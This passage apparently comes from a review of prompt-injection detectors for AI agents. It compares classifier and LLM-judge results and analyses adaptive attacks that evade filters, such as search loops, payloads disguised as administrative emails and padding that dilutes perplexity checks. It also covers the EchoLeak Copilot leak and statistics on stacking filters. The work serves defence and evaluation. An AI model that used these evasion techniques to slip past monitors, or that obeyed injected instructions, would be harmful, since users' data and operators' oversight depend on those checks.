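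Source code, product numbers and long web addresses also tend to split into short tokens. A filter calibrated on ordinary English prompts would probably flag many of them, especially if it checks short windows of text. These false alarms could make the method unusable for automatic blocking in a coding assistant, though it might still help decide which texts need a closer look. The filter would also miss a fluent translation into a language the tokeniser handles efficiently, and a few look-alike letters would barely change the average token length of a long email.

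#### Using a detector as capable as the protected model

The most direct way to narrow the gap between a detector and the model it protects is to use a detector that can interpret the same text. *Same Attack, Different Judge* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared large models with small classifiers on 100 tool results containing undisguised injections and 100 clean ones. Five large models, including GPT-6 Astra, each flagged 95–98% of the injections and none of the clean results. Among the small classifiers, the larger Prompt Guard 2 model flagged 64% of the injections and 5% of the clean results, and the smaller one flagged 11% and 4%.

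So large models had a big advantage even before any disguise. Li and colleagues didn't test disguised injections, but they did test disguised harmful requests on the five models and on Jev, a commercial judge that returns probabilities instead of text. When the requests were translated into Chinese, each judge missed 8–14% of those it had originally flagged. Some of this may be noise, since the five large models changed 4–9% of their verdicts when they received identical text again. Jev changed only about 1%, so the translation clearly affected it. Jev also missed 10% of requests in Base64 and 9% with digits in place of letters, but none with look-alike characters.

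Making a detector larger doesn't eliminate the effect of disguising text, at least among smaller models. Oblakov and colleagues tested three versions of Qwen3Guard, a family of detectors from Alibaba, on the same harmful Russian requests with and without disguises.

| Parameters | Plain requests missed | Disguised requests missed | Harmless disguised requests flagged | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
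| 0.6 billion | 14% | 21% | 12% | 37 ms |
| 4 billion | 9% | 18% | 4% | 97 ms |
| 8 billion | 8% | 15% | 5% | 153 ms |

The larger versions made fewer errors, but disguises still added 7 to 9 percentage points to the miss rate at every size. A model as large as the protected one might do better, but more slowly. In Li and colleagues' tests of harmful requests, the five large models took a median of about 4 to 24 seconds per verdict, compared with 0.7 seconds for Jev.

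Even a capable detector must receive the same text as the model it protects. If an attacker splits an instruction between an email and a calendar entry, a detector that checks each one separately may find nothing wrong. Checking everything the agent has received so far would solve this problem, but the detector would have to process a longer text after every tool call.

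## Why do unfamiliar and purpose-built attacks get past detectors?

A trained detector learns from the attacks in its training data, so it may miss attacks written in another style even when nobody is trying to evade it. An attacker who is trying to evade it can keep revising a payload until one version passes. Many successful payloads also read like routine requests, and the text alone often doesn't reveal whether the sender was authorized to make them.

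### Unfamiliar attacks

In *PromptSleuth*, Wang, Zhang and Gu (2025) fine-tuned Meta's Prompt Guard 2 classifier on an existing collection of attacks. Before fine-tuning, it missed 59% of them. Afterwards, it missed none and raised no false alarms. They then changed the content of the attacks but kept their structure, and the fine-tuned classifier missed 85 out of 100. It had apparently learned the wording of its examples and little about injections in general. They don't report how the original classifier did on the altered attacks, so it is unclear whether fine-tuning made it better or worse at recognising them.

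They also built a benchmark with three tiers. The easy tier repeats techniques from older benchmarks. The medium tier adds new ones, such as emotional appeals, promised rewards, threats, and instructions wrapped in a data format. The hard tier uses old and new techniques in inputs that mix several tasks. The table gives results for DataSentinel, which checks whether a detection model still repeats a secret key, and PromptArmor, which asks a language model to find the injection.

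| Tier | Attacks missed by DataSentinel | Clean inputs flagged by DataSentinel | Attacks missed by PromptArmor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| Medium | 55% | 40% | 12% |
| Hard | 28% | 100% | 35% |

The lower miss rate on the hard tier is no improvement, because DataSentinel flagged every clean input there, making it more likely to flag a clean input than an attack. The clean inputs probably also contained several tasks, which could make the detection model drop its key. On the medium tier, ordinary known-answer detection, which lacks DataSentinel's special training, repeated the key every time, so it missed every attack and raised no false alarms.

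PromptArmor had the best trade-off on the hard tier, where it missed 35% of attacks and flagged 12% of clean inputs. Its 65% detection rate is within the review's 60–80% range. Shi and colleagues, who developed PromptArmor, had found miss rates below 1% with large models on four standard templates. Likely reasons for the difference are the unfamiliar attacks and the smaller guardrail model, GPT-4.1-mini, that Wang, Zhang and Gu used in most of their tests.

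Some of the benchmark's numbers are doubtful. A separate table reports that DataSentinel missed 67% of attacks overall, although it missed no more than 55% on any tier, and an average can't be higher than all of its parts. The paper also reports false positive rates of up to 100% for delimiters and similar prompting methods, even though these methods don't classify inputs. The broader finding is better supported, since DataSentinel missed 49% of attacks on AgentDojo, the same share that Shi and colleagues found.

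### Detecting the task instead of the wording

Wang, Zhang and Gu argue that attackers can vary their wording endlessly but always want the model to perform an unauthorised task. Their detector, PromptSleuth, therefore compares tasks. A language model summarises the application's permitted job in two to five words, does the same for each task it finds in the input, and labels each of those tasks as related or unrelated to the permitted job. The detector flags the input if any task is unrelated.

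For an assistant that summarises emails, the lunch email would yield something like "announce lunch" and "add penguin remark". The second has nothing to do with summarising, however politely or urgently the attacker phrases it.

With GPT-5-mini, PromptSleuth missed fewer than 0.1% of the attacks in its own benchmark and flagged fewer than 0.1% of clean inputs. On AgentDojo it missed 3.4% of attacks and flagged 2.4% of clean inputs. With GPT-4.1-mini it also missed fewer than 0.1% of the attacks in its own benchmark, but it flagged 14% of clean inputs, mainly because it misclassified parts of the data as tasks. GPT-5-mini was much slower than GPT-4.1-mini. A check with GPT-5-mini took 13.6 seconds, while the same model took 5.6 seconds to answer a trivial question.

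These results are good evidence that comparing tasks helps with unfamiliar wording. But the same people built the detector and the benchmark, and both rest on the assumption that an injected task is unrelated to the permitted one. AgentDojo includes cases where the two are related. If the user wants a cheap hotel and the injection asks for the most expensive one, the method describes both tasks as "book hotel". The method also depends on a precise description of the permitted job, which a general-purpose assistant may not have.

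The benchmark doesn't test attackers who know the method. Such attackers would try to write injections that look like part of the permitted job.

### Attackers who adapt

Researchers call an attack adaptive if the attacker tailors it to the defence, but the word has two senses. *PIPETTE* (2026) separates "defense-adaptive" attackers, who know how the defence works, from "iterative-adaptive" ones, who query the system repeatedly and revise the attack after each response. An attacker can be both. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) assumes the attacker knows every technical detail except secret credentials, which is the usual assumption in computer security.

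Many detector tests include neither unfamiliar nor purpose-built attacks. Shire and Kim, for example, state that the attacker in their benchmark gets no feedback and doesn't adapt.

Jia and colleagues tested an adaptive attack on Attention Tracker, which detects injections by tracking where a model directs its attention. They used GCG, the automatic search method, to search for injections that would get a low suspicion score from the detector and also make the model give the attacker's answer. When the search could change only the short text that introduces the injection, the miss rate on the tasks from Liu and colleagues rose from 0% to 66%. When it could also change the injected instruction, the miss rate reached 96%. On the exam questions, where the detector already missed 69% of ordinary injections, it missed all the adapted ones.

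Every text that evaded the detector also made the model give the attacker's answer. However, the method requires access to the model's internals. The model had only 1.5 billion parameters, and the tests covered just 50 and 25 combinations of tasks.

#### Twelve defences, four methods of attack

In the largest such study, *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. The researchers came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations. Their methods all repeat the same loop of proposing candidate attacks, scoring them and using the promising ones to produce the next batch.

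They ran this loop in four ways. Gradient methods use a model's internals to choose better tokens. Reinforcement learning trains an attacking model on its successes and failures. Search uses a language model to rewrite the best attempts so far. The fourth method was a public competition with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

The detectors were tested with search and the competition, on 80 scenarios from AgentDojo. After each attempt, the search received the detector's verdict and confidence score, along with the output of the protected model, which another language model turned into a score from 1 to 10. The search could make up to 800 attempts per scenario.

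The table gives the results with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the protected model.

| Defence | Success of a fixed attack | Success of the search | Median attempts to first success | User tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 14 | 75% |
| Prompt Guard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| Model Armor, a Google service | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
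| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |

A success rate of 90% means that in 90% of the scenarios the search found at least one payload that got past the detector and also took over the model. The detector may have flagged dozens of attempts before that, so the rate isn't the share of payloads it missed.

PIGuard resisted purpose-built attacks best and stopped every fixed attack. But it cut the share of user tasks completed from 74% to 39%, so it must have blocked a lot of legitimate text. Nasr and colleagues doubt that the detectors' small gains in robustness would last if operators tuned them to an acceptable false positive rate. Prompt Guard barely reduced the agent's usefulness, but it stopped few fixed attacks.

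The choice of protected model mattered as much as the detector. With GPT-5 Mini, the fixed attack never worked, even without a defence. The search succeeded in 75% of scenarios both without a defence and with Prompt Guard, 81% with Protect AI, 56% with Model Armor and 49% with PIGuard. Protect AI can't have made the attacks easier, so its higher figure is probably due to chance and the exclusion of some scenarios from that test. Nasr and colleagues ran the search once per scenario and note that results vary a lot between runs.

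Spotlighting, the method that marks outside text, made almost no difference with Gemini. With GPT-5 Mini, it reduced the attack success rate from 75% to 47%. The second result conflicts with the paper's conclusion that prompting defences add no robustness, though a single run is weak evidence either way.

The competition's participants did better than the search. On 29 scenarios that both attempted, the search succeeded in 69% and the participants collectively succeeded in all of them. Among those who tried every scenario, the best individual succeeded in 75%. Participants found 265 working attacks against Spotlighting alone. They weren't told about the defences, but they could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls. The collective comparison somewhat favours the participants, because up to several hundred people worked on each scenario, while the search had one run.

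#### DataSentinel

Nasr and colleagues trained a model by reinforcement learning to attack DataSentinel. The user's task was to judge the sentiment of a text and the attacker's was to decide whether it was spam, or the two tasks were swapped. The attack had to make the protected model do the attacker's task while the detection model still repeated its secret key. It bypassed the defence in every case, and the protected model did the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about as well as with no defence.

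In the published example, the payload redefines the user's task rather than telling the model to drop it. Judging sentiment becomes one step in deciding whether the text is spam. DataSentinel trained its detection model to react to a competing instruction, and this text hardly seems to contain one.

The attacking model had help that a real attacker wouldn't get. It received the description of the method from the DataSentinel paper, and its score included how likely the detection model was to repeat the key. The attack shows that optimisation can find texts that defeat DataSentinel, but not how easily someone without that score could find them.

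### A legitimate request and an attack can have the same words

Nasr and colleagues found that many successful payloads had no obvious harmful content and contained no instruction to ignore the user. These payloads presented the attacker's action as an administrative step, such as sending a notification that company policy required before the assistant could show a list of participants. A detector that flagged such messages would also flag many legitimate ones.

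Suppose the lunch email ends with a request to send the list of guests and their allergies to the caterer at a given address. The assistant should probably help if the organiser wrote the request and the address is the caterer's, but the request is an attack on the guests' private data if an outsider wrote it and the address is the outsider's. The text can be identical in both cases, and a detector that receives only the text would then have to classify them the same way.

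This sets a limit on any detector that uses text alone. Let $p_a(x)$ be the probability that an attacker sends text $x$, and $p_c(x)$ the probability that the same text arrives as a legitimate request. The detection rate $D$ and the false positive rate $F$ on such requests then satisfy

$$D - F \leq \frac{1}{2}\sum_x \left|p_a(x) - p_c(x)\right|$$

The right-hand side measures how much the attacker's texts differ from legitimate ones, from 0 for no difference to 1 for no overlap. If it is 0.3 and the operator tolerates 1% false positives, no detector can catch more than 31% of these attacks. If attackers imitate legitimate requests perfectly, the detector flags attacks and legitimate requests at the same rate. Better training can't raise this limit, since it depends on the texts and not on the detector.

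Real attackers rarely imitate that well, and the outsider's address may be a clue. But recognising that the address belongs to an outsider requires an address book or some other record outside the email.

*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) builds this dependence on context into its definition. An indirect prompt injection has to meet two conditions: the instruction comes from a source without authority, and the resulting action doesn't serve the user's objective. In symbols, the second condition is

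$$H_a(a_t, \mathrm{Tr}_{t-1}, o_0) = 0$$

where $a_t$ is the agent's action, $\mathrm{Tr}_{t-1}$ is the record of its earlier steps and $o_0$ is the user's original objective. If a user asks a cooking agent to follow a recipe, the instruction to bake at 350°F comes from a source without authority, but following it serves the user's objective, so it isn't an injection. A detector that receives only the recipe can't check this.

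Some detectors do receive the user's request. *AgentWatcher* (2026) gives a monitoring model the user's task, the outside text and the protected model's response, along with a rule that harmless instructions needed for the task don't count as injections. This should handle the recipe example. Whether it would handle the caterer example is less clear, because sending allergies to a caterer can be part of arranging a lunch, and the monitor would still need information about whose address it is.

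*The Devil is in the Context* (2026), which classifies indirect injections along nine dimensions, similarly finds that some properties can be read from the instruction, while others require knowledge of the task or the system. It adds that an instruction isn't always acceptable just because the text came from a trusted source. For example, a colleague's genuine email may contain a passage copied from an attacker.

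Authorisation, the rules about who may make a system do what, is therefore part of the issue. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes prompt injection as a way to bypass those rules. For example, an outsider who can't read the guest list gets an assistant with access to read it for them. On this view, filtering malicious text without limiting what the agent may do treats only a symptom. The paper also warns that limits on the agent address only part of the cause if they ignore the influence of untrusted text, which could still lead an assistant that may email caterers to email the wrong one.

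### When the forbidden output is perfectly defined

Input filters fail for reasons beyond the difficulty of telling a legitimate request from an attack. *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan, 2024) removed that difficulty by defining an output as unsafe if it contained the word "purple" and safe otherwise.

The researchers fine-tuned three small language models to avoid a particular word, then added input defences, including paraphrasing and a perplexity filter. The table gives the share of 285 test questions on which the system avoided the word. The fixed attack is a GCG suffix optimised without taking the input defence into account.

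| Model and defence | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-IT, paraphrasing | 100% | 10% |
| Vicuna, paraphrasing | 100% | 38% |
| Llama 2, paraphrasing | 99.6% | 18% |
| Llama-IT, perplexity | 100% | 0% |
| Vicuna, perplexity | 100% | 7% |
| Llama 2, perplexity | 100% | 24% |

The adaptive attacks were simple. Against paraphrasing, the attackers wrote a prompt that got the paraphraser to leave part of the text unchanged. Against the perplexity filter, they added enough ordinary prose to lower the prompt's average perplexity.

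Kim and colleagues argue that an input filter never examines the output it is supposed to prevent. It relies on a proxy, such as whether the prompt looks strange, and attackers can look for prompts that pass this check and still produce the forbidden output. Checking the output directly avoids this problem. If answers must not contain the word "purple", a program that searches each answer for that word stops every violation, whatever the prompt.

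The argument is convincing, but the experiment supports it less strongly than it appears to from the numbers. The attackers had full access to the models. Kim and colleagues claim that no classifier based on perplexity or length could have stopped their attack, which seems too strong because the perplexity filter averaged over the whole prompt, so ordinary prose diluted the gibberish. A test of short windows would probably have found it. They also studied a user who misuses a model, not an outsider who plants text in an email.

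An output check works well against injections only if the forbidden output is easy to define, as a known secret is. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), an automated attacker tried to extract secrets over hundreds of rounds, launching more than 20,000 attacks on nine configurations of defences. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed, but ordinary program code that checked responses for leaks let none through in 15,000 attacks. A program can find a known secret by searching for a string, but that method wouldn't detect an email sent to the wrong caterer.

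### Repeated attempts

Even without learning anything from failure, an attacker can simply try again. If a detector catches a share $D$ of attacks and each attempt is independent, the probability that at least one of $n$ attempts gets past it is

$$1 - D^n$$

With a detection rate of 70% and ten attempts, this is $1 - 0.7^{10}$, or about 97%.

| Detection rate | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
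|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 30% | 97% | over 99.9% |
| 90% | 10% | 65% | over 99.9% |
| 99% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

To keep the probability below 5% over ten attempts, the detector would need a detection rate of about 99.5%.

An injection that gets past the detector succeeds only if the protected model follows it. If the model follows 2% of the injections that reach it, each attempt against the 70% detector has a 0.3 × 0.02, or 0.6%, chance of success. The chance of at least one success is about 6% in ten attempts and about 45% in 100. For a model that follows 26%, the chance is about 56% in ten attempts.

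Real attempts are not fully independent. If the attacker sends the same email ten times, most detectors will return the same verdict each time, and the probability of getting through stays at 30%. Small variations on one idea raise it only slightly. Attackers also differ. Suppose the detector always catches half of them and catches the other half 40% of the time. The average detection rate is still 70%, but after ten attempts only about half of the attackers will have got anything through. For attackers who don't learn, such differences can only lower the 97% chance of success, because the average of $D^n$ is never smaller than the $n$th power of the average of $D$, where $D$ is the detection rate for each attacker and $n$ is the number of attempts.

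An attacker who studies each failure makes later attempts better, which is why Nasr and colleagues could use a search to take over Gemini in 94% of scenarios despite Prompt Guard.

### Can defenders make adaptation harder?

Operators can see repeated attempts and limit how many each sender gets. In the tests by Nasr and colleagues, the median successful search with a detector in place took 20 to 46 attempts against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 45 to 110 against GPT-5 Mini, so a limit of ten would have stopped most of the successful searches. But limits count only attempts on the live system, and some senders can get around them by changing addresses. Anyone can also download Protect AI's classifier, Prompt Guard, or PIGuard and practice on a private copy. An attack developed on one model may fail on another, though Kim and colleagues note that such attacks often transfer.

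An operator can also hide the detector's score, and often its verdict too. Someone who plants text in an email may never learn what the assistant did with it, so these experiments gave attackers more feedback than they would usually get. No comparison isolates how much the score helped. The competition suggests the score isn't essential, since participants succeeded by watching the agent. Keeping a defence's design secret helps somewhat. MELON is a detector that runs an agent a second time on a different task and checks whether it makes the same tool calls. With Llama 3.3 70B as the protected model, the search succeeded 76% of the time without information about MELON and 95% with full information.

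Developers can retrain a defence on the attacks that defeated it. Kim and colleagues retrained their fine-tuned models on ten suffixes that had made the models say "purple". The retrained models avoided the word every time when tested with ten new suffixes made for the old versions. Against suffixes optimised for the retrained models, they avoided it at most 9% of the time. Retraining did make the attacker's search longer. For one model, it took about 2,300 steps, up from 500.

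Training against an attacker that keeps improving may work better. Nasr and colleagues note that in image recognition, only this training gave real robustness, and only to the types of attack used in training. DataSentinel was trained against a simulated attacker that could change only a short linking string. *CoER* (2026) proposes training a more capable attacking model and the defended model against each other, and continuing to train against old attackers so that the defence still works against them.

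Another option is to combine detectors that rely on different signals. Munirathinam argues that evading several independent signals is harder than evading a stronger version of one. Two independent detectors that each catch 70% of attacks would together miss 9%, and the chance that at least one of ten independent attempts gets through would be about 61%, compared with 97% for a single detector. But Nasr and colleagues report that their attacks still worked against several detectors combined. A payload that reads like an office memo may well pass all of them for the same reason.

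#### Are such attackers realistic?

Nasr and colleagues assumed a well-resourced attacker because they wanted to know whether each defence can be broken, not how much effort that takes. Their results therefore don't predict how often a filter will fail in an ordinary week, when perhaps few attackers will run hundreds of optimised attempts against one email assistant.

*BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence about the attacks that occur in practice. The AI company Perplexity supplied web pages that its browser agent had read between September 2025 and September 2026. The benchmark contains 32,187 injections from these pages, each in a page with a clean copy for comparison, and a smaller number from an earlier collection. When replayed unchanged, attacks from the benchmark succeeded on only a few percent of tasks.

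Detectors also do fairly well on the benchmark. The table shows results for HTML pages, with detection rates calculated from the published accuracy and false positive rates.

| Detector | Attacked pages flagged | Clean pages flagged |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe-Guard, trained on similar pages | 98% | 1% |
| GPT-6 Astra, asked for a verdict | 97% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, asked for a verdict | 80% | 4% |
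| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters, asked for a verdict | 11% | 1% |

These rates are probably somewhat optimistic. Perplexity's own classifier and a set of pattern rules selected the pages, so injections that escaped both never entered the collection.

The objection is therefore partly right, because a test on fixed attacks can represent the crude attacks that make up much of today's traffic. But Chen and colleagues also let an automated attacker revise these injections using feedback from the target agent. The average success rate rose to 79% across the agents, and to 95% for the most vulnerable. These figures measure attacks on agents, not evasion of BrowseSafe-Guard, but they show that a payload's first failure is weak evidence that later versions will fail.

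### Failed attacks are weak evidence of security

When a defence withstands an adaptive test, the attack may have been too weak. *RAISED* (2026), which presents a way of training agents to resist injections, handles this well. It tested its defence with an existing adaptive attack, but in most configurations the attack never succeeded and so had nothing to learn from. The paper leaves the runs out of its results and states that a failed optimisation isn't evidence of robustness.

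Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) give a reason for that caution in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*. The only public adaptive attack they could reproduce rarely worked, even on the previous generation of models. Attacks from an earlier human competition succeeded less than 1% of the time on recent Gemini models and some Claude models. These results made the problem look nearly solved.

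They then built a stronger attacker, in which teams of AI agents search for payloads in parallel, share notes and copy one another's best attempts. In each of 100 scenarios, the agents tried to make a model call a tool unrelated to the user's request. Most of these calls were harmless, so a model couldn't resist just by recognising dangerous actions. The attacker found working injections against even the most robust models, and every model became substantially less resistant when more capable agents ran the attack. The Gemini models ran without their external defences, so the study doesn't measure how much an input filter would have helped.

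## What do input filters add in deployed systems?

An input filter can reduce how often attacks succeed, but one that misses a fifth or more of them can't make an application safe. How much a filter helps depends heavily on the model it protects. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports tests by the safety company Gray Swan that measured how often an attack succeeded within 15 attempts. The rate was 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% for Nvidia's open model Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

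If a filter catches 70% of injections, and all attempts are independent and equally likely to work, the attack success rate falls from 2.3% to 0.7% for Gemini and from 94.3% to about 55% for Nemotron. The filter prevents far more successful attacks on Nemotron, but Nemotron with the filter is still much more vulnerable than Gemini without it.

### The case for and against an imperfect filter

An operator who rents a commercial model can't retrain it but can put a filter in front of it. A small classifier adds little delay, and it works well enough against an attacker who sends one crude payload to thousands of addresses and never follows up.

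A filter also gives the operator alarms to investigate. Microsoft (2025) sends alerts from its injection classifier, Prompt Shields, to the same system as a company's other security alerts, so that staff can connect them. These alerts could help against a persistent attacker. If the filter catches 70% of injections and the model follows 2% of the rest, an attacker needs about 167 independent attempts on average for one success, and the filter flags about 117 of them. If staff review the alarms and group them by sender, they could block the attacker long before then.

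False alarms are the main argument against automatic blocking. The detector in the inbox example caught 70 injections and wrongly flagged 495 clean emails, so blocking would lose about seven legitimate emails for every injection stopped. If the model would have followed only 2% of those injections, the operator loses about 350 legitimate emails for every hijack prevented. That might be acceptable for an assistant that can make payments, but not for one that only writes summaries. Hermon and colleagues similarly argue that defences that lead a model to ignore suspicious text have no single setting that suits every deployment, because the right one depends on how much harm a hijack would do compared with losing text.

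A filter can also do harm if an operator gives the assistant more access because of it. Suppose the filter cuts the number of successful attacks by 70%. If the operator then grants permissions that make each success more than 3.3 times as damaging, the expected loss is higher than it was without the filter.

### Microsoft's email challenge

*LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a public challenge built around a simulated email assistant. Between December 2024 and April 2025, 839 participants made 461,640 submissions in two phases. Each submission was an email, which succeeded if the assistant retrieved it, the defences failed to flag it, and the assistant then sent a message with the right content to the right address. Participants knew which defences they faced and learned which of these steps had worked, but couldn't see the assistant's output.

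The defences were Prompt Shields, a language model acting as a judge, Spotlighting, TaskTracker, and a combination of all four. TaskTracker compares a language model's internal activations before and after the model processes the outside text, to detect signs that the task has changed.

In the first phase, the assistant sent exactly the message the attacker wanted in about 24,400 cases, and detectors flagged the attacker's email in about 21,400 of them, or 88%. This figure pools several defences and levels of difficulty, so the organisers later ran each detector on every attack that had triggered the email tool. They set the thresholds of Prompt Shields and TaskTracker so that neither flagged any of their synthetic clean emails, and the judge flagged none either.

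| Detector | First-phase attacks flagged | Second-phase attacks flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt Shields, first version | 60.4% | 42.5% |
| Prompt Shields, updated version | 67.8% | 48.7% |
| TaskTracker with Phi-3 | 76.1% | 89.6% |
| TaskTracker with Phi-3.5 | 94.9% | 99.1% |
| TaskTracker with Phi-4 | 88.1% | 99.8% |
| Language model as judge | 99.4% | 96.5% |

The first-phase results for Prompt Shields, a filter that Microsoft sells, fall within the review's 60–80% range. But both versions caught fewer than half of the second-phase attacks. The organisers had strengthened the defences for that phase and blocked close copies of earlier attacks, so participants had to find new ones.

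Munirathinam's pattern rules did much better on a sample from the same challenge, but that sample was mostly direct override phrases. Abdelnabi and colleagues, by contrast, report many attacks disguised as ordinary email. The sample may also have included crude submissions that never triggered the tool.

The defences also differed in how many attempts attackers needed. Teams that beat Prompt Shields made an average of 89 submissions before their first success, compared with 159 for TaskTracker and 506 for the judge. These averages are rough because a few very persistent teams raise them. On the level where the attacker had to extract a figure from another email, with GPT-4o-mini as the protected model, 60% of the teams that tried beat Prompt Shields, 32% beat the judge and 17% beat all the defences together. Nobody beat the strengthened combination with GPT-4o-mini in the second phase, although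 there were only about a quarter as many submissions as in the first.

Emails flagged by a detector triggered the tool 19% of the time, compared with 4% for unflagged emails. Rewording a payload to get past a filter may therefore make it less effective, which would be a benefit that detection rates don't measure. But some unflagged emails were probably failed experiments, so the real effect could be smaller.

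The challenge used older models, but many of the attacks still work on newer ones, so a filter in front of those models would still have many attacks to stop. When the organisers replayed attacks without further tuning, GPT-5 mini followed 47% of them and GPT-5 with extensive reasoning followed 23%.

### EchoLeak

*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) analyses a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant with access to a company's emails and files. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that a single email from an outsider could make Copilot leak internal data without the user clicking on anything. The email got past Microsoft's injection classifier because it read like an ordinary business message to a person. Other safeguards meant to stop data from leaving also failed.

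Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025 and published an advisory in June. The attack worked in a demonstration, but Microsoft found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw in a real attack.

The classifier's failure to stop one email became serious because Copilot processed an outsider's text while it had access to confidential files, and the application offered a way to send data out. Removing either condition would have prevented the leak even though the classifier had failed. One successful email can't be used to estimate the classifier's detection rate, since the same classifier may have stopped thousands of others.

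### Results with and without safeguards

Google's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* describes the performance of classifier-based defences as "middling", even against attacks that Google had developed on an undefended model. Attacks that Google optimised against each defence did at least as well as the original ones in 16 of 24 comparisons.

The report's best results came from a warning, placed after the outside text, that told the model not to reveal private information. In a test where a calendar entry tried to extract a passport number, the strongest attack succeeded 94.6% of the time against Gemini 2.5, which Google had trained to resist injections. The warning reduced this to 6.2%. It had already reduced the rate to 10.8% on the older Gemini 2.0, so it accounted for most of the improvement. However, it could also stop a user from deliberately sharing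 private data with someone they trust, and the researchers suspect it is overfitted to this simple kind of attack.

Anthropic has published figures for its browser extension, Claude for Chrome, with and without added safeguards. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded.

| Model | Model alone | Original safeguards | Improved safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 | 13.8% | 10.7% | 2.0% |
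| Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 11.1% | 2.4% |
| Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |

The original safeguards reduced successful attacks by only 5–22%, and the improved ones reduced them by 80–86%. The attacker was automated and adaptive. It combined techniques known to work, and Anthropic gave it 100 attempts in each test environment.

Later models show a similar contrast. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's May 2026 system card reports that attacks on a browser agent running Opus 4.8 succeeded 31.5% of the time without safeguards and 0.5% with them. This test was probably harder than the earlier one, since attacks on Opus 4.5 in that test succeeded only 8.0% of the time without safeguards.

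Safeguards helped much less in a test of Opus 4.6 on a system with a graphical interface. VentureBeat reports that at least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time without safeguards and 57.1% of the time with them. In a restricted coding environment, none of the 200 attempts succeeded against the same model even without safeguards, so a filter there could only have added false alarms.

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on the Opus 5 browser agent succeeded in 129 scenarios. This is an excellent result, but even if the scenarios were a fair sample, about 2% of all such scenarios could still be vulnerable.

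Anthropic ran these browser tests itself. They are good evidence that protections outside the model can stop most attacks that would otherwise succeed. But "safeguards" may cover several measures, so an input filter may not account for all of the improvement.

OpenAI's recent gains against prompt injection come from training the model. Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026) describes how OpenAI trains an attacking model, GPT-Red, against its own models and then uses the attacks to train those models. GPT-5.6 Sol fails on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections. If models keep improving like this, a filter will have fewer successful attacks to prevent but will raise just as many false alarms. The 0.05% rate may not hold for attackers who work differently from GPT-Red, though, and GPT-Red achieved all three of its goals against a live AI agent that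 ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office.

### Adding a second filter

Two filters that each miss 30% of injections together miss 9% if, as assumed earlier, their misses are independent. Of 100 injections, the first filter lets 30 through and the second catches 21 of those. If the second catches only half that many, 19.5 get through, and the combined detection rate is 80.5% instead of 91%.

In general, if the filters miss shares $m_1$ and $m_2$ of attacks and $\rho$ is the correlation between their misses, the share that both miss is

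$$m_1 m_2 + \rho\sqrt{m_1(1-m_1)\,m_2(1-m_2)}$$

If two filters each miss 30% of attacks, the share that both miss is $0.09 + 0.21\rho$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between their misses. A correlation of 0.5 gives the 19.5% in the example. With a correlation of 1, both filters miss the same attacks, so the second catches no additional ones.

This calculation can be compared with real detectors' results from Microsoft's email challenge. The expected figures below come from multiplying the detectors' separate miss rates on first-phase attacks.

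| Pair of detectors | Missed by both, if independent | Actually missed by both |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt Shields and TaskTracker with Phi-3 | 9.5% | 11.0% |
| Prompt Shields and TaskTracker with Phi-4 | 4.7% | 7.6% |
| TaskTracker with Phi-3 and with Phi-4 | 2.8% | 7.3% |

The misses of the two TaskTracker versions overlapped most. The Phi-3 version caught 76% of attacks overall but only about 39% of those the Phi-4 version missed, roughly half the rate expected if their misses were independent. Both versions use the same method and training data, so an attack unlike anything in that data is likely to get past both. Prompt Shields works differently, and its misses overlapped much less with those of the Phi-3 version.

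Misses can also be correlated because some attacks are harder for every detector. If half of all attacks are crude and each filter misses 10% of them, while the other half read like office memos and each filter misses 50%, then each filter misses 30% overall. Even if the filters' errors are independent within each half, both miss 1% of the crude attacks and 25% of the memo-like ones. That averages 13%, compared with 9% if their misses were independent across all attacks. Attackers can raise the rate to 25% by sending only memo-like attacks.

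A second filter also adds false alarms. If each wrongly flags 1% of clean texts and the errors are independent, together they flag almost 2%. An operator could block only what both filters flag, but two independent filters with detection rates of 70% would then stop 49% of attacks.

Replacing a weak filter can improve detection more than adding another filter. The judge alone caught 99.4% of first-phase attacks, and adding Prompt Shields and both versions of TaskTracker raised this only to 99.8%. The extra detections may still be worthwhile, but tests by Nasr and colleagues showed that a stack of filters can also fail against an attacker who adapts to it.

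### Limiting the damage after a miss

Microsoft distinguishes probabilistic defences, which make an attack less likely to succeed, from deterministic ones, which guarantee that a particular attack will fail. Its classifier and Spotlighting are probabilistic, so Microsoft also designs its applications to limit what a successful injection can do.

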